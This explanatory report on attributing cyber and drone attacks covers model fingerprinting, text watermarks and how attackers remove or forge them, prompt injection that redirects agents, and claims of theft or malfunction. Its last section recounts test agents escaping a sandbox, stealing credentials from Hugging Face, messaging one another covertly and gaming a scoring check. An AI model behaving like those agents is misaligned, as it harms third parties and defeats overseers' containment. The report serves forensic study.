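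These methods cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model starts from its own random weights. A match can also mean that two models share an ancestor. If the software company's model matched one the navy uses, both might be fine-tuned versions of the same freely downloadable model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes using the changes that each stage of fine-tuning makes to work out which model is the parent and which is the child, without the owner's help.

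Similar training data can also make fingerprints misleading. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that some existing fingerprints largely reflect the subject matter of a model's training data rather than its descent. The paper's own method identified lineage correctly whether the later training used simple stories or program code.

### Questioning a suspect model

Investigators who don't have the suspect model's files can compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short, random pieces of text to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the next token each produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the test classifies the suspect as a descendant.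 The controls are necessary because unrelated models also agree on many answers.

In tests on more than 600 small models, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. These results depended heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls in a varied collection of models, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported matches were correct. With more questions, the method found more descendants but also reported more false matches, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models.

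*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests lineage with multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly, but consistently and confidently. It keeps the questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. Teachers can check for copying in a similar way, because two students may both know the right answer but are less likely to invent the same wrong one. In one example with 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned descendant gave the source's answer to 39, and an unrelated model gave it to 10.

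With the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false matches, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs. Four earlier methods, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, detected between 7 and 19 per cent. Much of that gap arose because the models were designed for differently formatted questions. When every model received questions in the same plain format, Stemma detected 89.8 per cent and the best earlier method 81.6 per cent. Neither team tested its method against an owner who changes a model's answers to avoid detection, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution.

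A developer who kept a record of the training data and its order can run a more rigorous test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each training text and checks whether that probability rises with the text's place in the order. A model derived from the developer's should show this trend, because models retain texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early on. Developers usually shuffle the training texts into a random order, so an unrelated model should show no such trend.

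The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough texts. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six had a p-value of at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models that went undetected but had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that the documentation of a widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, names the wrong training data.

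Few people outside the developer know the order of the training data, so a government would often need the developer's cooperation. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

### One false match in a thousand

False matches add up when investigators compare many models, as they do when searching a provider's sessions. If a lineage test wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of unrelated models, police who compare the seized model with 1,000 unrelated ones should expect one false match on average. The chance of at least one is about 63 per cent if the errors are independent. At Stemma's 1 per cent setting, police should expect ten false matches.

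The model-sharing site Hugging Face held about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. A test with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 2,900 false matches if run on all of them. If investigators accepted only p-values below one in 100 million, they would expect about 0.03 false matches. Tests that compare models' answers are therefore better suited to a short list of suspects drawn up from other evidence, while tests with exact p-values can also search a large collection.

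### Fingerprints that developers plant

A developer can also prepare for a later investigation by teaching a model secret pairs of keys and responses before releasing it. A key might be an ordinary question, and its response an unusual answer. If a suspect model gives the secret responses to these keys, it probably descends from the developer's model.

Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving each secret answer. If investigators try ten keys, the chance that it gets at least five right is about one in 40 million. They can therefore still identify a descendant that has lost half of its pairs. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that planting more pairs improves the trade-off between false and missed matches, and helps if some of the pairs leak.

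Planted fingerprints can survive fine-tuning. *UTF* (2024) uses tokens that rarely appear in training, and its trigger still worked after the researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on each of four datasets. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) plants a statistical signal in the model's answers instead of fixed responses. In tests on three open-weight models, it was more robust than two methods based on secret prompt-response pairs.

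This approach works only if the developer planned ahead and is willing to reveal the keys. A state that trains its own model for secret attacks has no reason to do either for its victims.

### When only the agent's output survives

Investigators who have only an agent's requests and commands can sometimes use a decoy to get more information from it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that hand over passwords or similar rewards only after the agent names its model and writes some text, such as a log entry for a planned change. A program then compares the agent's wording with samples from known models.

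A program that used both the declared name and the writing style picked the right model out of 15 in about 90 per cent of attacks. Using style alone, it was right about half the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. The program always picks the closest model on its list, so it could mistake a private model for a public one that writes similarly.

Agents often misname themselves even when nobody has told them to. About a third gave at least one false name, and on one decoy 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. Someone who found that name in the port's logs and believed it could accuse the wrong provider.

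Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name. The declared name was then right in 8 per cent of attacks, down from 95 per cent, but the accuracy of the style comparison fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. This was an easier test of style, because the program already had samples of the same models doing the same task. The agents were also not told to change how they wrote.

The same team identified the agent's framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, in 92 per cent of attacks. They distinguished between four frameworks using details such as how long each one waits before giving up on a slow request. In one real campaign, investigators had an easier job because the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files that named the model, DeepSeek, and the framework, Hermes Agent.

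Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether the order of a model's training data can help show that the model produced a text, using only the text itself. Without retraining, they needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most intruders leave behind. When they retrained copies of the original model on the last part of its data in a different order, a few hundred tokens could be enough. But in experiments with very small models, fine-tuning the original on as little as 1 per cent of its training data made the method fail.

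### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately puts in a model's text to make it easier to trace. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on a "green list". Before the model writes each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random-number generator, which places a fixed share of the vocabulary on the green list. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often without readers noticing.

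Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The detector then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where:

- T is the number of tokens checked;
- G is the number of those tokens that were on the green list;
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list;
- z is how far G exceeds the number expected in unmarked text, measured in standard deviations.

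Suppose investigators find a 200-token message, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green for each token. Then T = 200 and γ = 0.25, so unmarked text should contain about 0.25 × 200 = 50 green tokens. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the message contains 90 green tokens, z = (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating text as watermarked when its z-score is above 4, which should happen by chance about three times in 100,000. For a z-score of 6.5, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a probability of about three in 100 billion, but an exact calculation gives about seven in 10 billion, some 20 times higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that the z-score produces more false matches than the theory predicts. The difference hardly matters for one message but could matter in a search of billions.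 Repeated phrases can also inflate the score, so the detector should count each only once.

### Why commands and code carry less signal

If 45 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the 200-token message, a 20-token command contains nine green tokens instead of the five expected by chance, which gives a z-score of only about 2.1. At the same share, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold of 4.

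Commands and code are also predictable. After the first few characters of a standard loop, there may be only one sensible way to continue, so the model writes the same token whether or not it is green. Suppose the model has no real choice for half of the 200 tokens. About 25 of those 100 tokens will be green by chance. If 45 of the other 100 are green, the total is about 70 and z falls to about 3.3, below the threshold.

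*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes a watermark for code that skips predictable tokens, both when adding the watermark and when testing for it, so that they don't dilute the signal. The method still can't mark a short command in which the model has no choice of tokens. A phishing email or a long report about stolen files is therefore a better place to look for a watermark than the commands used to steal them.

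### Watermarks in use, in open weights and in actions

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that SynthID, its watermarking system, would mark text in the Gemini app and on its website. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the company believed this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that SynthID has since marked more than 20 billion pieces of AI-generated content, a figure that is not limited to text.

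SynthID may not help much in tracing an intrusion. Google announced the text watermark for a chat app, but agents usually reach a model through a programming interface. The public checks described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* cover images, video and audio, none of which a hacking agent needs to produce. A watermark is more likely to help with a fake video released alongside an attack, such as one showing the port's own staff starting the fire.

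Open-weight models are harder to watermark. The green-list program runs while the model is writing, so someone who runs the model on a private computer can leave it out. A developer could instead train the watermark into the model's parameters, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning often destroys such watermarks. The signal in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* held up better, but an attacker can also choose an unwatermarked model.

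A provider could in principle mark an agent's actions as well as its words. An agent often has several equally good next steps, such as which of two folders to open first. The provider could use a secret rule to label half of the options "green" and make the agent slightly favour them. The same formula applies, with γ = 0.5. If the agent takes the green option 70 per cent of the time, the detector needs about 100 such choices to reach a z of 4. A long intrusion, such as the one at Hugging Face, may contain that many. But the victim's logs record only what the agent did, so the detector might have to guess which other steps it considered.

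### Can an attacker always remove a watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a "strong" watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer, that the attacker can make small changes with a reasonable chance of keeping it good, and that a series of such changes can reach a wide range of other good answers. After enough changes, the attacker has a good text with little connection to the original, and so to its watermark. In experiments, the attack removed the watermarks of three text schemes with only minor loss of quality.

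The assumptions are reasonable for an email, which an attacker can write in many ways. They are less convincing for specialised work in which the attacker cannot tell a good answer from a subtly wrong one, though Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. They may also fail for a command that has only one correct form, but such a command cannot carry a watermark anyway.

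The proof allows for removal attempts that fail or damage the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if every token of a 1,000-token text is green and an attacker changes 200 of them in the most damaging way, z is still about 6.3, high enough to detect the watermark. *MarkSec* (2026), which compares attacks on several kinds of watermark, finds that counting only removals can overstate an attack's practical strength, because some attacks also damage the text. Watermarks can therefore still catch careless attackers, but the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a particular model did not write the text.

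### Forged marks and false claims

An attacker may prefer to keep a watermark and misuse it. *DualGuard* (2025) describes attacks in which someone adds harmful content to text that a marked model wrote. The detector still finds the watermark, and the model's owner gets the blame for the addition. If an attacker adds a 20-token threat to the 200-token message, about five of the new tokens will be green by chance. The message then has 95 green tokens out of 220, and z falls only from 6.5 to 6.2. Investigators should therefore test the incriminating sentence separately, although it may be too short for a conclusive result.

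*MarkSec* also covers attackers who learn enough about a watermark to produce new text that carries it. Such an attacker could write an entire message that appears to come from another company's model. A very high z-score shows that chance is a poor explanation for the green tokens, but it doesn't rule out forgery.

Fingerprints can be abused in a similar way. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone who has a model's files can find its natural fingerprints and falsely claim to have made it. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a dishonest developer can register a fingerprint designed to match models that other people trained independently. An accuser could use the same method to fabricate evidence that an attacking model came from a rival's laboratory.

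*iSeal* uses a planted fingerprint tied to a private key and has a judge choose the questions. For any lineage test, investigators can similarly have a neutral laboratory choose the questions, controls and threshold before it examines the suspect model.

### Who had the model?

Even a perfect match identifies only the model, not who used it. If the port's investigators prove that the agent ran on DeepSeek, they have learned little about whether China was involved, because people all over the world can download DeepSeek models. An attacker who wants to frame a country can use a model made there without forging anything.

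A match is the strongest evidence when few possible attackers had the model. Suppose other evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that the navy ran the attack, and the navy would certainly have used the model. If 30 per cent of the other possible attackers would also have used it, a match raises the chance to about 27 per cent. If only 1 per cent of them could have had it, the chance rises to about 92 per cent.

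The best find would therefore be an unpublished model, such as one that the navy had fine-tuned on its own charts of the port. The files on the seized computer might match a copy on a naval server more closely than they match any public model. The navy could then no longer plausibly deny any connection to the model, but it could still say that someone had stolen a copy.

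## Testing a claim of theft, hijacking or malfunction

An owner who can't deny that a drone or AI model was its own may claim that someone else was using it or that it malfunctioned. If either claim is true, there should be traces of what happened. Suppose the port's neighbour had said that thieves took the drone from a naval store a week before the strike. The store should then be missing a drone, and someone there should have noticed the loss.

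### What a real theft leaves behind

| Trace | What investigators should find if the claim is true | What a guilty owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss report | The owner told the police, an insurer, a supplier or an ally before the attack | File a false report in advance, which may put others on guard |
| Custody records | The entries stop making sense at the time of the theft, and a later stock check found the item missing | Alter its own records cheaply, but not copies that a supplier or inspector holds |
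| Revoked keys | The owner blocked or changed the secret codes as soon as it noticed the loss | Revoke them after the attack at almost no cost; revoking them earlier could disable its own weapon |
| Signs of intrusion | A cut fence, a strange login, or files copied at an unusual hour | Fake them on its own premises and computers, but less easily in an outside company's logs |
| Use that does not serve the owner | The targets suit somebody else | Attack some targets that hurt its own interests, and bear the damage |

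A loss report filed before the attack strengthens a claim of theft more than the lack of one weakens it. Suppose that 60 per cent of owners who really lose a drone report it before the attack, while only 2 per cent of guilty owners file a false report in advance. A report multiplies the odds of a real theft by 30. The lack of a report lowers those odds by only about 60 per cent, because many honest owners notice the loss too late or keep quiet out of embarrassment.

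If the navy says someone hijacked the drone in flight, its ground station should have logged the loss of contact and the crew's attempts to regain control. If the navy encrypts its commands, it also has to explain how the hijacker got the keys. Sending false satellite-navigation signals may require no keys, but it only misleads the drone about its position.

### EternalBlue: a tool that anyone could download

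In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) tools including EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files. In May EternalBlue helped spread WannaCry, malware that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. In June it helped spread NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then around the world. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

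The NSA had built EternalBlue, but there was good evidence that the agency had lost control of it. The Shadow Brokers had been advertising stolen NSA tools since August 2016. Microsoft repaired the flaw in March 2017, a month before the leak, and the Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. Such a warning is convincing because the NSA would lose the use of EternalBlue on any computer whose owner installed the repair. The attacks also hurt American companies and an ally's hospitals, which served no obvious American purpose.

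After the leak, finding EternalBlue in a network did almost nothing to identify who had used it. But other attackers may have a tool long before it becomes public. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group with suspected links to China had used versions of related NSA tools by March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the group got the tools without breaking into the NSA, and the NSA may have had no loss to report.

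### Turla: a theft the owners did not notice

Turla, a hacking group with suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service, attacked targets mostly in the Middle East with tools that made the attacks look Iranian. British and American investigators spent two years on the case, according to Computer Weekly. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, were very likely Iranian, and that their Iranian owners almost certainly did not know Turla was using them (NSA and NCSC, 2019).

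Turla had the cryptographic keys needed to give the tools commands, which could have meant it was working with the Iranians. However, Turla did not know where all of their backdoors were, and a partner could have asked for a list. Turla searched at least 35 countries for one type, a hidden program that lets an intruder back into a web server. A log file from one victim showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses and marked some "MAY BE SHELL".

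The investigators also found signs of the theft. Turla had put malware on computers the Iranian group used for its operations, and from there it copied passwords, lists of victims and the code needed to build Neuron. On some victims' machines, the tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla had connected to it later. Anyone who looked only at the installation would have blamed the Iranians for Turla's connection too.

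The conclusion is more believable because neither the United States nor Britain had an obvious reason to clear Iranian hackers. The case also shows that an honest denial can fail most of the tests for theft. The Iranians could not report the loss or revoke the keys if they did not know about the theft. Investigators should therefore give little weight to the lack of a loss report when the suspected thief is a skilled intelligence service.

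### Stolen models, stolen keys and redirected agents

To run an AI model elsewhere, a thief needs its parameters, also called its weights. At one byte each, 700 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes, which take about an hour and a half to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company that says hackers stole its model should look for that traffic in its network records. The traffic may be hard to see if the thief copied eight gigabytes a day for three months, and there will be none if an employee carried the files out on a portable drive.

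A developer can make a leak easier to trace by marking the copies it gives to customers. When Miqu-70B appeared online in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral was not answering an accusation, so it had little reason to invent the story. A developer cannot recover leaked weights or switch them off the way it can revoke a stolen account key. An early report is therefore especially valuable, although companies and navies have reasons to keep such losses secret.

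If a customer claims that its account key was stolen, most of the evidence is in the model provider's logs. If the claim is true, the malicious sessions should come from network addresses the customer has not used before, while the customer's normal work continues. The key may also be in public code, where programmers sometimes leave keys by mistake. A guilty customer could easily publish its own key as an alibi, but the dates may expose this if the attack began before the key became public.

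The owner of a stolen key may honestly take weeks to notice the theft, as in the month-long political hacking campaign that Anthropic described. A claim of theft is harder to believe from a customer who paid a bill for 50 times the usual amount without complaint.

An attacker can also redirect someone else's agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file it will read. If this happened, the agent's transcript should contain the hidden text before the first harmful step. Investigators can then run the same agent many times with and without the text. If it attacks the port in 30 of 100 runs with the text and in none of 100 without it, the text probably caused the attack.

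This still would not show who wrote the text. An operator could put the instructions on a web page and send its own agent there, so investigators need to find out who created the page and why the agent visited it. They should also look for other agents that read it. If several unrelated agents tried to attack the port after visiting the page, the operator's story becomes much more believable.

In July 2025, someone inserted an instruction to wipe users' files and delete their cloud data into the published code of Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant. Amazon withdrew that version and said a syntax error had stopped the code from working. If the code had worked, users would have had good evidence that they were not to blame, because the malicious version was dated and everyone who installed it received the same instruction.

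### What a malfunction looks like

To test a claim of malfunction, investigators have to compare what the machine did with how such machines fail. Navigation faults often scatter drones, and most then come down in fields. If several hit fuel tanks and radar stations, somebody probably aimed them. However, a shared fault, such as a map error, can move every drone the same distance in the same direction. Investigators can check for this by shifting all the impact points on a map by one distance and direction. If the shifted points line up with military targets across the border, the drones may have been aimed at those targets.

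The fault should also match earlier failures under similar conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability, because the place and the user both matter. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory. The article also separates real malfunctions from predictable misbehaviour. Some missiles home in on the strongest radio source in view, and near a city that may be a civilian transmitter. A missile that hits the transmitter has worked as designed, and the mistake was to fire it there. (AI models that act against their operators' wishes raise a similar problem, but the evidence about them is mostly in instructions and logs.)

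If jamming sent the drone off course, as the owner claims, there should have been interference at that time and place. Nearby aircraft and ground stations may have recorded it, and other drones in the area should have had trouble too. The lack of a warhead makes it less likely that the owner meant to destroy a target such as a fuel terminal, but the owner may still have been testing air defences, for which an unarmed drone is a good choice.

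The owner's conduct is also evidence. An owner who loses control of a dangerous machine has a reason to warn the people in its path and to release data that would support the owner's account. An honest owner may still do neither, as India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 suggests.

### The Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 125 km into Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area near the town of Mian Channu. The missile had no warhead and hurt nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. On 11 March, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

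Pakistan said an internal inquiry was not enough and demanded a joint one. It also asked India seven questions, which appear in Dawn's *Pakistan demands joint probe into Indian missile fiasco* (2022). Pakistan asked, among other things, why the missile had not destroyed itself, whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, why India had said nothing until Pakistan announced the incident, and whether "rogue elements" had been handling the missile.

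Another question was how the missile came to turn towards Pakistan. The Wire's *India needs to come clean on accidental firing of missile* cites Pakistani air force officials as saying that it abruptly turned north-west and spent about half its flight over Pakistan. That would be odd for a missile drifting out of control, but a working missile launched by mistake might do it by following a route stored in its memory. The stored route would have been useful evidence for a joint inquiry.

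India disclosed little at first. The Wire pointed out that the defence minister's statement to parliament did not name the missile, launch site or branch of the armed forces involved. In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures (DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022)). Pakistan called India's measures "totally unsatisfactory" and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Pakistan rejects India's closure of probe into accidental missile firing*.

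More details emerged because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* describes the air force's reply. An internal inquiry, which heard 16 witnesses, found that the missiles' "combat connectors" were still plugged into a junction box when the crew moved a launch vehicle by road for an inspection, and that the vehicle's commander then launched a missile. Sharma blamed two other officers for ignoring safety warnings, including a bright red one about firing a live weapon, and said he could not have prevented the launch. The air force rejected his account.

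India first blamed a "technical malfunction", which suggests that the equipment failed, but the air force later described people launching a working missile through carelessness. NDTV, reporting on Sharma's case, says that the launch happened during a simulation exercise, not during maintenance. A changing story usually makes a denial less believable, but here the later version was more embarrassing to India, and India never changed its claim that the launch was unintended.

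The court case is better evidence than the dismissals because the two sides had opposing interests. If a superior had ordered an attack on Pakistan, Sharma could have defended himself by saying so, though secrecy laws might have discouraged him. In press accounts of his case, he accuses other officers only of negligence. The government's lawyer also admitted in court that the incident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Independent's *India's government says missile misfire in Pakistan could have led to war*.

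The circumstances also fit an accident. Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the missile hit no military target and that relations between the two countries were fairly calm at the time. India might still have fired the unarmed missile to test Pakistan's air defences, but the confused and costly aftermath makes this unlikely. The US State Department said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident.

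India's account of an unintended launch is therefore probably true, even though India failed two of the tests by taking two days to confirm the launch and refusing to share its data. The air force told the court that it had avoided holding a court martial partly because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the firing. Such interest would be a sensible reason to withhold data about a secret weapon, whether or not the owner was guilty.

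### The drones over Poland, 2025

The Polish case is harder to judge. Polish officials first reported 19 violations of the country's airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025, and later 21. Investigators eventually found more than 30 drones at 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). The first violation came at about 11:30 p.m. and the last at around 6:30 a.m.

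The investigators concluded from the flight paths that the drones took off from mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and from occupied territory. Several crossed Belarus. One came down near Mniszków in central Poland, about 300 km from the Belarusian border. The investigators' findings do not support an early Associated Press report, carried by Newsday (2025), that debris fell 554 km inside Poland.

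The drones were Gerberas, a cheap Russian type used mainly as a decoy to distract air defences. According to the Dutch think tank Clingendael (2025), photographs of the wreckage showed that many carried extra fuel tanks instead of explosives.

Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Its defence ministry said the drones that had "allegedly" crossed the border had a maximum range of 700 km, and offered to hold consultations, according to benborges.xyz's *Russia says it has no plans to strike Poland* (2025). The BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?* notes that Russia did not deny that its drones had entered Poland. The Kremlin said there was no evidence that the drones were Russian.

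The claim of an accident came from Belarus, whose chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that electronic warfare by Russia and Ukraine had sent drones off course. He said Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania and shot down some of the drones (European Pravda's *Belarus claims that it shot down some drones that veered off course* (2025)).

Russia's argument about range is weak. The nearest launch area, the western end of the Bryansk region, is nearly 800 km from Mniszków. A drone with a range of 700 km could not have reached the village even if jamming had pushed it straight there, so the drone that did reach it must have had a longer range. Polskie Radio reports that Gerberas can fly far beyond their normal range when they carry extra fuel and no warhead.

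The jamming explanation deserves more attention. According to Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors*, Gerberas probably have basic satellite-navigation antennas that are easy to jam or to spoof with false position signals. The drones had previously strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, though never in such numbers.

Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist, told the Associated Press that a jammed drone would normally land or turn back, while a spoofed one could fly off course. Many military drones can navigate without satellite signals, using gyroscopes. Withington thought drones navigating this way could have flown so deep into Poland only if Russia had given them a mission there. His argument is less convincing if the cheap Gerbera drones had poor backup navigation.

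Poland relied heavily on the number of drones. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said one or two might have crossed through a technical malfunction, but it "defies imagination" that 19 had. Poland's deputy foreign minister made a similar argument at the UN Security Council and added that the violations had lasted seven hours (Sydorenko, 2025).

This argument works well against a claim of separate faults. Suppose that Russia launched 400 drones and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland. On average four would stray, and the chance of 19 or more would be about one in 25 million. But if a single spoofing transmitter misled a whole group, 19 strays would need only one cause. To test this, investigators would have to compare the drones' tracks with recordings of interference and check whether drones on similar routes to Ukraine had gone astray at the same time.

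In October 2025 Sikorski gave two more reasons to doubt that the drones had strayed by accident (Polskie Radio, 2025). He said that they had all come from one place and that all were unarmed, whereas drones that strayed from the attack on Ukraine would have included armed ones too. Investigators have since named several launch areas, which contradicts his first point. His second point is not conclusive because, according to Meduza, Russia's armed drones are better protected against jamming than the Gerbera decoys. Jamming could therefore have diverted the decoys and left the armed drones on course.

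The extra fuel tanks suggest that Russia prepared the drones for long flights, but decoys aimed at western Ukraine might need them too. Some of the drones also carried Polish SIM cards, and Rzeczpospolita adds that a Ukrainian news site had reported the discovery of a modem with Polish and Lithuanian cards two months earlier. Russia may have been preparing to use Polish mobile networks. But a Polish card can also connect to Ukrainian networks, so the cards do not prove that Russia planned to send the drones into Poland.

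A deliberate incursion is still more likely than an accident, because so many drones flew so far into Poland over seven hours and earlier accidents had been much smaller. But the public evidence does not prove it. Shortly afterwards, NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, said that the alliance did not yet know whether the incursion was intentional. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Polish investigators lean towards the view that it was deliberate, meant to test Polish procedures and also to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles, but their reasoning is secret. If several flight controllers contained waypoints deep inside Poland, publishing those waypoints would provide stronger evidence against the jamming story than the number of drones does.

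### Which signs a guilty owner could fake

A guilty government loses almost nothing by apologizing, opening an internal inquiry or offering talks. It loses a little more by dismissing officers, but it can quietly reward them later. Staging years of litigation in which the officers and the air force contradict each other would be much harder.

Scattered crashes can be cheap to fake. If a foam decoy costs $10,000, an attacker can send 30 of them to crash in fields for $300,000 and hide one aimed drone among them. An attacker testing air defences loses nothing by leaving out the warhead, but doing so may defeat the purpose of an attack on a fuel terminal. A guilty state can also switch on its own jammers during the attack, but it would have more trouble making the interference that other countries record match every turn its drones made.

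An attacker would find it difficult to invent a history of similar faults after an attack, because other countries would have seen the earlier crashes. But the attacker could create such a history beforehand by letting harmless drones stray across the border for months. Investigators should therefore ask whether the owner tried to fix the fault, since armies do not usually ignore a fault that makes them keep losing drones they need elsewhere.

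An accurate warning before impact supports a denial, because a deliberate attacker who gave one would risk letting the victim shoot the drone down or clear the area. If the neighbour's navy had radioed the port ten minutes before the strike and given the drone's true position, its claim that it had lost the drone would be much easier to believe. A telephone call the next morning would add very little.

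Flight data is also hard to fake if the owner hands it over before learning what the victim's radar and the wreckage show. The port's government should therefore ask the navy for the drone's flight log before publishing its own radar track. If the navy claims theft, investigators should likewise ask when the drone disappeared before they reveal when anyone first saw it in use.

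## Testing a claim that an AI model acted without orders

An operator who says its AI model attacked somebody without orders has already admitted that it owned and was running the model. Only the operator's intent remains in dispute, and most of the evidence about intent is on the operator's computers. OpenAI made this claim in July 2026 about an intrusion into Hugging Face, and then released far more evidence than a hostile government is likely to.

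### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its public models, and it ran the agents on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. On 8 July, agents reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

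In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed an intrusion on an autonomous system of AI agents but could not name an attacker. It did not know whether the agents ran on a provider's model or an open-weight one. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, three matches joined the two investigations on 20 July:

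- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after discovering that the attacker had them.
- The hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same outside storage account appeared there too.

Each match has another possible explanation. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where others could have found them. The storage account belonged to a stranger whose credentials were also public, and an attacker can plant a hostname to implicate someone else. But a second intruder would have had to match OpenAI's agents on all three within a few days. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

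### Why outsiders believed that nobody ordered the attack

The announcement identified the operator but didn't establish whether the operator intended the attack, because a company that had ordered its agents to steal from Hugging Face could also have blamed a test.

Hugging Face's records made OpenAI's account easier to check. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events by 16 July, before OpenAI gave its account, and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying that it worked from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs. According to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 44 per cent of the actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. GTG-1002, whose human operators approved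 the main stages of each attack, mostly worked during office hours. The weekend peak therefore suggests that nobody was approving these agents' steps, though somebody could have given them an order on Friday.

The agents' motive also fitted the test. OpenAI (2026) first explained that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but the outside reviewers later found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but their recorded reasoning shows they assumed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

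Some figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this explanation. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many had found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although that group made up only 22 per cent of the test. The agents that used the server this way were therefore overwhelmingly those with tasks they could not solve. The motive explains less well why the agents took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, which a commercial spy would also want.

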